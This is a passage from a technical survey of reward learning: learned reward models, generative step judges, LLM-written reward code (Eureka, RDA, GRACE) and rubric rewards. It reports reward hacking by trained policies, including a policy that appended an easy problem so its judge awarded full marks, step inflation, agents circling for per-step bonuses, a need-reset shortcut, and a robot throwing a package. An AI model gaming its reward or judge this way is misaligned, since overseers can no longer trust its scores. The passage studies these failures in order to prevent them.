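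Training with the resulting reward produced better policies than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The reward worked best when the classifier scored only the end of the reasoning. On the GSM8K school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% this way, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only 38.4% when the classifier scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward sometimes kept rising without a lasting gain in accuracy, and that this happened more often when every token was scored. The per-token scores were more useful for finding errors. When the team planted one mistake in a correct solution, the sharpest fall in reward was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

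The method doesn't need an outside checker, but it does need a final answer that the program can match with the expert's, so it doesn't work for essays or poems.

### Learning from expert answers where no checker exists

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use expert answers without requiring a match. Their method, RARO, starts from the policy that would be best for a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β:

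π(a | q) ∝ π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q) / β)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and π_ref is the reference model. Making the expert's answers more probable under this policy requires raising the reward for expert answers and lowering it for the policy's answers, as in the alternating procedure above.

RARO's classifier is a language model, the *critic*, which reasons before it decides. It sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer, and both get a smaller reward for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess once the two answers were equally good, which would make the policy's reward random. The same model serves as both critic and policy, and the critic also trains on stored answers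 from earlier in training so that it keeps recognising old mistakes.

The table compares RARO with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models. The models have 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other tasks.

| Training method | Countdown puzzles solved | DeepMath problems solved | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
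| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the model's scores for the expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

GPT-5 compared the poems, but the reward did not use its judgements, so the gain is unlikely to come from the policy learning GPT-5's particular preferences. The expert's poem still won three quarters of the comparisons.

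RARO came closer to matching a real checker where answers are easy to check. With the smaller model, it fell 3.3 points short on Countdown and 9.6 on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, so the critic probably makes more mistakes on DeepMath. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered the smaller model's DeepMath score from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

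### Judges that explain their verdicts

A *generative reward model* writes its assessment as text. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained such models to judge each step of a mathematical solution, without using known answers:

1. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems.
2. Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times, marking each step correct or incorrect.
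3. A majority vote settled the label of each step, and the team kept one written check that agreed with the vote throughout.
4. Qwen2.5-14B learned to reproduce these checks.

The team also labelled 788 steps by hand. The voted labels matched theirs on 89% of steps, and labels from a single check matched on 76%.

One version of the reward model gives only verdicts, while another writes an explanation before each verdict. The table shows how well each version finds the first error in a solution, as measured on the benchmark ProcessBench, and how accurate a policy trained with that version is on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

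| Reward | F1 score for finding errors | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | – | 43.9% |
| Step verdicts | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Step verdicts with explanations | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The judge that explained its verdicts was slightly worse at finding errors, but training with its rewards produced the better policy, so choosing a judge by its error-finding score alone would have meant choosing the wrong reward. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had improved in other experiments even with random rewards. Here the model had first learned the answer format through fine-tuning, and random rewards then brought no improvement, so random rewards don't explain the gains from the judges.

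The procedure also works when a model judges its own solutions. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the solutions, checked them and served as the reward model, voting raised the F1 score from 61.8 to 65.1. Training directly on agreement collapsed after 150 steps, as in the majority-vote experiments. ScalePRM's votes are complete before the policy starts training, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing them. But it can still find outputs that the finished reward model scores incorrectly.

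### Three exploits of a generative judge

Rahman and colleagues found three such exploits. In the first, the policy appended a problem that it could already solve. For example, one policy was asked how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5, the walking speed, instead of 204, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix by a number. The judge gave the full reward of 1, apparently because it assessed the second problem. Within 50 to 100 training steps, both step-judging models gave nearly every response full marks, while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. The fix was a format check that gives no reward unless the response contains exactly one marked answer and ends there.

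The second exploit, *step inflation*, appeared when 40% of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct and 60% from the final verdict. The policy split simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with the same correct answer. If the judge marks one step wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 94.7% to 97.4%. The increase adds only 0.01 to the reward, but GRPO magnifies such small differences when all the answers in a group get the same verdict.

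The third exploit went in the opposite direction: the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. One reward formula divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, so each step of a correct ten-step solution earned 0.1, while the only step of a correct one-step solution earned 1.

To address these two problems, the team either used step penalties or ignored the step scores and rewarded only the judge's final verdict. The judge writes this verdict last, so it still draws on the step-by-step assessment. Rewarding the verdict alone gave 41.1% accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Using step scores only to reinforce the correct steps of above-average solutions and discourage the incorrect steps of below-average ones gave 44.0%. Without a step penalty, however, this method also led to longer and longer solutions, in which the judge noticed few of the errors.

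### When several rewards fit the same data

Even perfect labels may not determine the reward, because several reward functions can fit the data equally well, however much of it there is. This is called *partial identifiability*. For example, suppose an agent has to find an exit, and an episode ends when it gets there or after 100 steps. The true reward subtracts 0.1 for each step and another 0.5 for each collision with a wall. A second reward function adds 0.2 per step to the true reward. The labeller compares ten-step clips, and each clip's score is the sum of its rewards.

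| Behaviour | True reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step clip without collisions | −1 | +1 |
| Ten-step clip with two collisions | −2 | 0 |
| Probability of preferring the first clip | 73% | 73% |
| Reaching the exit in 20 steps | −2 | +2 |
| Wandering for 100 steps without collisions | −10 | +10 |

The extra 2 points per clip cancel out in every comparison, so no number of ten-step clips can distinguish the two rewards. But an agent trained on the true reward heads for the exit, while one trained on the second reward avoids it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this can happen in any task whose episodes vary in length. Here, comparing a complete 20-step episode with a complete 100-step episode would distinguish the two rewards.

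Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out when this holds for many kinds of data. For example, expert behaviour can't reveal whether a reward includes a potential-based shaping term, but such a term doesn't change the best policy. They also show that labellers' occasional mistakes can be informative. If people prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 55% of the time, the difference in reward between A and B must be larger than that between B and C. Labellers who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the three, which doesn't determine whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C.

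The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time. One reward gives 1 for the press whatever happens, and another gives 5 if the door opens and −3 if it stays shut. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour and can't be told apart from demonstrations. If the button later breaks and the door stays shut, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward and −3 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of actions change, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can give those actions any average value in the new environment.

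Most methods use one of the rewards that fit the data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across all of them. For the agent looking for the exit, this means leaving after 60 steps, which is 4 points below the best possible under either reward. Nobody wants this behaviour, but the 4 points are a useful measure of how much could be lost because of the missing information. If that loss is too large, the remedy is to collect more informative data.

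### What a learned reward assumes about its data

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the labellers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which doesn't match any group's ranking.

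The model also assumes that labellers' mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap between the outputs grows. Models used as labellers can have systematic biases instead. Pan and colleagues list a preference for a model's own outputs and a preference for answers in a certain position. Judging each pair in both orders can counter position bias, but collecting more labels without correcting a bias only reinforces it in the reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption about the expert's mistakes, so if the expert has a bad habit, the learned reward will favour it.

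A reward model's training data has to resemble the outputs it will score. As the policy's outputs move away from that data during its training, the scores can depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines changes to a text that keep its meaning but reverse the reward model's preference. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same source may not reveal such weaknesses, so *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also tests reward models on sources with different prompts and response styles.

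RARO and the robot methods that query a labeller throughout training reduce this problem by continually adding the current policy's outputs to the data. ScalePRM's judge stays fixed while the policy changes, and Rahman and colleagues suggest updating the two together as future work. New outputs help only if they are judged correctly. RARO relies on an expert answer to each training question, and a vision-language model that can't detect whether a peg is in its hole will mislabel the new images too.

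## Reward functions written as program code

Learned reward models are hard to correct, because nobody can find the line that makes one score a long reply above an accurate one. A reward function can instead be an ordinary program, and a language model can write it. In a simulator, such a program can read exact quantities, such as the height of a cube or the speed of a robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for generating such programs, gives the example of a robot that must lift a cube and hold it:

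R = R_reach + R_lift + R_hold

The three components reward the robot for moving its gripper to the cube, lifting it, and keeping it at the target height. A program like this runs fast enough to score thousands of simulated robots at once, and a person can read and edit it. But readable code can still reward the wrong behaviour, so a system that generates such programs needs a way to compare them.

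### The reward design problem

In 2009, Satinder Singh and colleagues distinguished the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the *fitness* by which its designer judges the result. The *reward design problem* is to find the reward whose trained policy has the highest fitness:

R* ∈ argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here A is the learning algorithm, A(R) is the policy it produces when it trains on R, F is the fitness of that policy, and E is the average over the randomness of training. For the cube, F might be the share of attempts in which the robot holds it for two seconds, so F = 0.8 if the trained robot succeeds in eight attempts out of ten.

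The best R can differ from F because F alone may be too sparse to learn from. R's components for reaching and lifting give the robot something to improve from the start.

The formula doesn't include a way to obtain F. For a task without a reward, finding F is the original problem again, since F has to rank finished policies as the intended objective would. A system that trains 40 policies and keeps the one with the highest F will also favour any policy that exploits a flaw in F, just as training a policy on R favours behaviour that exploits a flaw in R.

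### Eureka and its successors

*Eureka*, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to search for R. It repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each.
3. A task metric F scores the trained policies, and Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best one.
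4. The language model receives the winning code, its score, and a summary of how each component changed during training. It uses these to write the next batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. The resulting policies had success rates from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best function and showed the model how that function's rewards for reaching, pressing and centring changed during training. If the reaching reward rises while the pressing reward stays near zero, for example, the model can give pressing more weight.

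In the 2023 experiments, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most tasks. But Eureka needs people to supply the metric that defines good performance in step 3, as Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. A task with a correct metric of this kind already has a reward, though it may be too sparse to learn from. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping more than it supplies a missing reward.

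*Text2Reward*, from the same period, also uses a language model to write reward code. The model can revise the code using feedback from people, in which case human judgement replaces F.

Later methods mostly changed the search. Eureka builds only on the latest winner and so discards rewards that might have become good after two or three revisions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. To decide which branch to extend, RF-Agent adds up three quantities: the branch's score so far, a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The bonus is

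√(2 · log(N_parent + 1) / N_child)

where N counts visits. If the parent has 9 visits, a branch with one visit gets a bonus of 2.15 and a branch with four gets 1.07. The model's estimate helps early in a hard task, when every policy scores zero and F can't distinguish the branches. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 17 control tasks, but their search still maximises a metric that people supply.

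Such metrics can also be wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched policies from several methods on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The team then scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned similar scores. In a different benchmark, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

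### Metrics derived from the task description

Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove the need for a human-supplied metric. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a plain-language description of the task and the simulated machine, but not the simulator's source code. A language model first describes good behaviour and proposes a way to measure it. For an ant-like robot that should run forward as fast as possible, the measurement could be average forward speed. The model then writes one program that computes the measurement from recorded attempts and another that uses it to rank the candidate rewards. LEARN-Opt repeats this process to create three analysers, which vote on the best reward in each round.

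Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks and compared the final rewards with the simulator's default rewards. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on three tasks, which were balancing a pole, making a simulated ant run and opening a cabinet. On all five tasks, it did about as well as Eureka's best or better. But for both systems, the average over the ten runs was worse than the default on every task.

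The good results therefore depend on running the system many times and picking out the best run. In this comparison, Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run using metrics they had written themselves, such as the average distance between a drone and its target. Someone without such a metric would have to rely on LEARN-Opt's own measurements to choose among the ten runs, and the comparison doesn't test how well that works. The poor averages may be partly due to the language model, gpt-4.1-nano, which is small and cheap.

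A metric derived from a task description also leaves out anything the description doesn't mention. For example, "Open the cabinet door" leads naturally to measuring how far the door has moved, and a robot that wrenches the door open would score well on that metric.

### A vision-language model that watches the robot

*Reward Design Agent* (RDA), Lee and colleagues' system from the previous section, uses a vision-language model to watch the trained policy. In one test, the instruction for a simulated humanoid is to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact, and push it to the goal. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The package reached the goal, so the success metric still counted the attempt as a success.

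RDA first divides the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case. It then writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum with one component per subtask, and trains a policy on each. The vision-language model takes videos of every policy as input, scores each subtask between 0 and 1, and outputs a written explanation of each score. RDA averages these scores to get F and keeps the best reward function. Before the next round, it uses the explanations to make vague subtasks more precise and to revise the code.

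In one round, the robot leaned its upper body against the package instead of using its hands. The model gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and described the fault. RDA then made the reward for moving the package depend on both hands:

forward reward = (reward for forward speed) × min(left contact, right contact)

Suppose the speed reward is 0.8. A robot with contact values of 0.9 and 0.1 now gets 0.08, while one with 0.6 for each hand gets 0.48. Averaging the two hands would give the first robot 0.40, so using the minimum greatly reduces the reward for one-handed or careless pushing.

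Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. They measured success with the benchmark's own pass-or-fail criterion. To measure alignment, they used GPT-4.1 to rate, from videos, how well the trained policy followed the instruction, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
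| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| | Written by people | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Even without visual analysis, Eureka did nearly as well as RDA on the tabletop tasks, where there are fewer wrong ways to reach the goal. The difference in alignment was larger on the humanoid tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA's success rate is lower than Eureka's on some tasks. On the package task, RDA reached full success early, when its alignment was still 0.30, and further rounds raised alignment to 0.68. Most of the benefit came from visual analysis. In a test on the package and charger-insertion tasks, adding visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and adding subtasks raised it only to 0.84.

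However, GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 graded the result. Both are OpenAI models, and both judged videos against the same instruction. If both miss the same error, such as a weak grip, the search can settle on a reward that leads to that error, and the grading won't catch it. The advantage over Eureka is probably real, since the thrown package is a clear error, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

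*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles better. Its search uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to watch robots learn particular gaits, while three other models (one of them, Gemma 4, also from Google), simulator measurements and human raters judge the results. People preferred ROOT's robots to those of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than the model ratings might suggest. The model ratings could also be badly wrong. The three models gave one competing method 3.94 out of 5 for a trotting robot, although it scored 0% on the measure based on foot contacts, speed and survival.

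*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested RDA independently and found it less consistent on humanoid and care tasks than on simpler ones. An observer can see whether a robot has pressed a button, but may not be able to tell whether it has washed a patient properly. People also had this difficulty, and their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Some of that disagreement may come from flaws in the benchmark scores, given the robots that hopped backwards.

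The same team improved RDA with five simple changes, one of which gave the judge numbers from the simulator along with the images. The improved version came second among the methods compared, behind a variant that selected rewards using the benchmark's own reward. Its search never used the benchmark score, but the team chose the five changes by their effect on that score in four tasks, so the method's design was still partly based on a human metric.

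### Searching without a description of the task

Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026), in *WATERFALL*, go further and withhold the task description as well as the success metric from the language model, which knows only which observations and actions are available to the agent. One test uses a small grid world with a key, a locked second room, an artefact, a guardian with a lethal ray and a deceptive chest that ends the episode. The agent discovers the second room only by unlocking it, and until then the reward generator may not use information about it.

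WATERFALL writes ten reward programs, using a different persona in each prompt to make the programs varied. It trains a policy on each and has a vision-language model compare the policies' behaviour in pairs. The pairs are chosen by a *Swiss tournament*, as in chess, where candidates with similar records meet in each round. Five rounds take at most 25 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45. A language model then decides whether to continue with a candidate, drop it, revise its reward, or declare the task solved.

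On tasks with hidden parts, WATERFALL's rewards led to better policies than Eureka's, even though Eureka received the goal and the true success metric. Triantafyllidis and colleagues also checked the judge's choices in the guardian world against success measured on episodes the judge had not seen. The judge picked the more successful candidate in 169 of 180 comparisons (93.9%). Across all the main experiments, WATERFALL declared a task solved 11 times. In 10 of these cases, at least 80% of the training runs completed the task in half or more of their final episodes. The tournament seems to make these declarations more reliable. When a single call judged all the candidates together, the system declared the guardian world solved after 20 million steps although it was not.

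With no task description, the vision-language model must infer the objective from its pre-training. This is easy when the environment contains a locked door, a key and a treasure chest. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives. A model shown a humanoid beside a package could not determine whether its owner wants the package pushed, carried or left alone. WATERFALL shows that a system can find a goal that the environment suggests, but not that it can find the goal a particular person has in mind.

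### Reward code from demonstrations

Demonstrations can supply the missing information about what people want. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, combine reward code with inverse reinforcement learning. Their method needs neither a task description nor a success metric. It measures the fitness of a reward program r by how well the program separates the expert's states from others:

f(r) = E_expert[log D] + E_other[log(1 − D)], where D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π)

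Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the action taken. D rises from near 0 to near 1 as r increases, so fitness is greatest when the program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the rest.

The adversarial methods in the previous section improve a neural network by making small adjustments to its weights. Program code can't be changed that gradually, so GRACE has a language model rewrite it. The language model is given the current program, some states the program scored wrongly, and the rewards it gave them. GRACE keeps the fittest programs, trains a policy on the best one, and adds that policy's states to the "other" group. If the policy has found a way to earn reward without doing what the expert does, the next rewrite can draw on examples of it.

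In four simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained on GRACE's rewards performed fairly close to those trained on the true reward. When GPT-4o wrote the code, the ant-like robot scored 5,707 with GRACE, 6,239 with the true reward and 5,521 with GAIL, an established adversarial method. The humanoid scored 5,809 with GRACE, 6,455 with the true reward and 6,521 with GAIL. GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls per task to find a reward.

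GRACE uses less compute for training policies than Eureka's loop does, because it can compare thousands of programs on recorded states and train a policy only occasionally. But Sapora and colleagues found that some rewards with good fitness separated the recorded states well and still led to poor learning. In those cases, they had the model reshape the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's path.

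### How generated reward code fails

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues examined why many generated rewards don't work. They found two common faults and a rarer one:

- *Reward flooding*: a small reward at every step adds up to more than the reward for finishing the task.
- *Misunderstood interface*: the code uses the wrong number for an action, for example, or reads information that doesn't exist.
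- *Weak shaping*: the intermediate rewards are too small to guide the agent.

The flooding example comes from DoorKey-8×8, the grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. One program gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose reaching the goal pays 1, an episode lasts at most 640 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99, the value used in the experiment. If the agent takes T steps forward and then reaches the goal, its discounted reward is

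0.02 · (1 − 0.99ᵀ) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99ᵀ = 2 − 0.99ᵀ

| Behaviour | From the bonus | From the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal after 20 steps | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Reach the goal after 200 steps | 1.73 | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Walk in circles for all 640 steps | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The agent's total reward grows the longer it delays, so the best policy never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus b received at every step forever is worth b/(1 − 0.99), or 100b, which exceeds the goal's reward of 1 whenever b is above 0.01. If the bonus were 0.005, circling would be worth at most 0.5, so the agent would do better to finish. Giving the bonus only once per milestone, such as the first time the agent picks up the key, also removes the incentive to circle.

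Wang and colleagues built a system that looks for such faults after a short trial run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without completing the task. The model then revises the code, up to three times. The success rate in DoorKey was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the model's first attempt and 97.6% after revision.

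This rule also needs a success measure. In two running tasks without one, the software recorded every attempt as a failure, so the warning appeared in every round and the model kept removing working parts of the reward.

### What the revisions contributed

The increase from 58.3% to 97.6% overstates the effect of the revisions, because the prompt for the revised rewards also listed common mistakes to avoid, which the prompt for the first attempt did not. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on two tasks with three language models, giving both conditions the same full instructions and the same first draft. The second task, KeyCorridor, requires the agent to find a key in one room and unlock another.

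| Language model | Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Revision raised the average in five of the six rows, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

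The experiment could detect only large and consistent effects, so the result doesn't show that revision is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged, yet the corrected p-value is 0.75. The p-value measures how often randomly swapping "before" and "after" would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With four changed runs there are 16 possible arrangements, and two of them are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value before correction can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125.

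Clearer instructions and a stronger model may matter more than the revision loop. With full instructions, Haiku's first drafts in DoorKey succeeded 79.2% of the time, and none of the programs in this comparison misused the interface. Choosing among several rewards also works well. When Wang and colleagues generated three independent rewards and kept the one that did best in a short trial, DoorKey success was 92.3%. A further test covered every combination of five rewards and five random starting points. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in DoorKey results, with a wide margin of error. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that generated rewards vary greatly and that much depends on picking a good one.

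### A searched reward that a new action broke

Selection can remove only the faults that show up during the search. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, demonstrates this with a simpler kind of search, which adjusts twelve numbers in a fixed formula instead of having a language model write code. The formula gives the agent four "needs", one each for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need h starts at 0.5, and the matching event lowers it. The agent's reward is the fall in the total

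V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where the weights w are among the numbers that the search chooses. In the selected reward, the weight for picking up an object is 0.632, so the first pickup pays 0.632 × 0.5², or 0.16. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening never grow back, so each pays only once per episode. The agent can't earn more than the starting value of V, about 0.64, however long it continues. The reward is therefore safe from the circling problem.

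Metoyer searched 240 candidate reward functions on two tasks, DoorKey-8×8 and another with a locked door. On a harder KeyCorridor task not used in the search, the selected reward gave an average success rate of 0.457 over all of training, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone. A hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door reached 0.768.

Metoyer then trained new agents in DoorKey with one extra action, which set all four needs to zero without penalty. Taking this action at the start gave an agent the whole 0.64 at once. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents trained with only the task reward in a separate experiment did better, averaging 0.286.

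Pressing the button and then solving the task would have given the agent more reward than doing either alone. But after the agent pressed the button, it got no extra reward for picking up the key or opening the door, so the reward no longer guided it towards the goal. A limit on the total reward had stopped the agent from collecting reward endlessly, but it did not preserve the rewards for the steps that helped it learn the task.

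The search couldn't have rejected the reward function over this weakness, because no agent had a reset action during the search. Eureka and its successors also choose reward functions by training results in a fixed simulator, so they have the same limitation. Metoyer recommends selecting reward functions in environments that include foreseeable exploits, and on tasks that differ more in structure.

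## Written criteria graded by a language model

A reward program can use only what code can measure, and nobody knows how to write code that directly checks whether a medical answer explains its advice or a story's ending makes sense. But people can write these requirements as sentences, and a language model can judge whether an output meets them. A list of such criteria, usually with weights, is called a *rubric*.

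### From criteria to a number

Let wⱼ be the weight of criterion j, and let cⱼ be 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

A criterion can also describe a fault and have a negative weight. The denominator should then include only the positive weights, so that a response that meets every requirement and has no faults scores 1. Alternatively, the rubric can reward the response for avoiding the fault. Both versions rank responses the same way, because w(1 − c) and −wc differ only by the constant w. The wording has to match the sign of the weight, because giving "does not mention the risks" a positive weight would reward the omission.

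One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data concerns a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of amount). The reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is also dangerous. Four criteria from its rubric, slightly simplified, are:

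- applies the formula correctly (weight 5)
- recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5)
- explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (weight 4)
- recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection (weight −1)

The positive weights add up to 14. The table scores four invented answers.

| Answer | Points | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
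| A: calculates 780, recommends 150 and explains why | 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 | 1.00 | +1.52 |
| B: calculates 780, explains why to start with less, but recommends 400 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.64 | +0.25 |
| C: recommends 150 without a calculation or explanation | 5 | 0.36 | −0.76 |
| D: calculates 780 and recommends all of it without a warning | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.29 | −1.02 |

Training would make answer B more likely and answer C less likely, even though C's dose is right and B's is far too high. In a weighted sum, good working can make up for a wrong dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by setting the reward to zero if the response fails any essential criterion. The original rubric labels the formula and the dose as essential, so B, C and D would all get 0. Training would no longer reinforce B, but in a group without an answer like A, every reward would be 0 and the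 policy would learn nothing.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model read the reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini then graded 16 responses per question. In the *explicit* version, it judged the response on each criterion separately and the formula combined the verdicts. In the *implicit* version, it read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10.

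The implicit version did better overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, the set of health conversations with physicians' criteria, and by 7% on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning what this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is easier to trust because the questions have known answers.

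A further experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

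The rubric and the reference answer each added about eight points alone and twelve together, so some of the rubric's benefit comes from the information in the reference. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about faults left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the criteria about faults did not help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

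They also point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. If that criterion is whether the answer matches the known one, and its weight is 1, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One reward can therefore combine exact checks with judged criteria. However, the formula doesn't specify how to determine c, the score for each criterion. A program that compares two numbers gives the same verdict every time, while a language model judge can be wrong or inconsistent, so a longer rubric scored by a judge isn't necessarily as reliable as an answer check.

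### Where the criteria come from

The simplest way to generate a rubric is to give a model the question alone. This works for stated requirements, such as a word limit, but the model has to guess the rest. A reference answer adds facts that the question doesn't contain, such as the dose of 150 mEq. If there is no reference, the Compute as Teacher method described earlier draws criteria from a merged version of the policy's own responses.

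Other methods compare a better answer with a worse one. *QUBRIC* (2026) shows the rubric writer a stronger model's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. It asks for criteria that cover what the better answer adds, what both answers share, and how to avoid the flaws in the worse one. Each criterion must test one thing and contain every fact needed to check it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares expert human writing with the model's continuation of the same text, and learns new criteria after each round of training until it can no longer find a gap between the two. As in inverse reinforcement learning, these comparisons can pick up irrelevant differences in style.

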